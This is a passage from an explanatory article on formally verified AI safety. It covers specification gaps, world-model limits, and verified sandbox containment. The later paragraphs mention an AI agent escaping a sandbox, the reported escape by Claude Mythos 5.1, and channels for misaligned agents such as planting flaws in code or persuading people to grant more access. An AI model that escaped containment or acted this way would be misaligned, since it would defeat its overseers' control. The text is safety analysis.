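A correct proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the kernel would accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Ammann says that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will come to depend on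 the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people examine these, for example by showing edge cases and counterexamples.

### Whether anyone can model harm and the world

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI concerns the same weakness. The proof applies only to the world model, so it may not rule out harm in the real world. Suppose the water tank's sensor gets stuck at 4 metres. The network then adds 2 metres of water an hour, users take at most 1 metre an hour, and the tank overflows within about six hours. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the world model didn't include stuck sensors.

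Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose assistant can fail, as engineers can for a tank. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body, and proving that advice is harmless would require a model of the person who reads it. Harm also has no mathematical definition. A specification that counted only deaths and injuries would permit manipulation, while one that prohibited all influence on people would prohibit useful advice. A capable system that searches for ways to reach its goal within the specification may find harmful cases that its authors forgot to cover.

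One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for what actually happens. The tank proof holds for any demand between 0 and 1 metre, without a forecast. Ammann's programme aims to represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A second program can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a simple backup controller if they disagree. This check would catch the stuck sensor, because the level should be rising while the pump runs. But the more possibilities a model allows, the harder the proof becomes and the more cautious the system has to be.

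A better reply is to choose verification targets that people can describe precisely. Sandbox software, which confines an AI agent, is a good candidate because its surroundings are mostly a computer that engineers designed. The property "no program in the sandbox can read a file outside it" can be stated without defining harm. A proof of this property would hold whatever the agent's goals are, even if the agent is trying to escape. A sandbox verified this way could prevent escapes like the one by Claude Mythos 5.1.

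Such a proof would still depend on the hardware working as described. It also wouldn't cover what the agent does through permitted channels, such as hiding a flaw in code that people later install or persuading someone to give it more access. The objection is therefore convincing against a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant, but much less so against verified containment. Containment limits the damage a misaligned model can do but provides no evidence that the model is aligned.

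The 2026 Singapore Consensus is similarly cautious, concluding that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It expresses hope that quantitative bounds could one day provide the kind of assurance that exists for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and it includes proofs about AI-written code and containment among the possible approaches.
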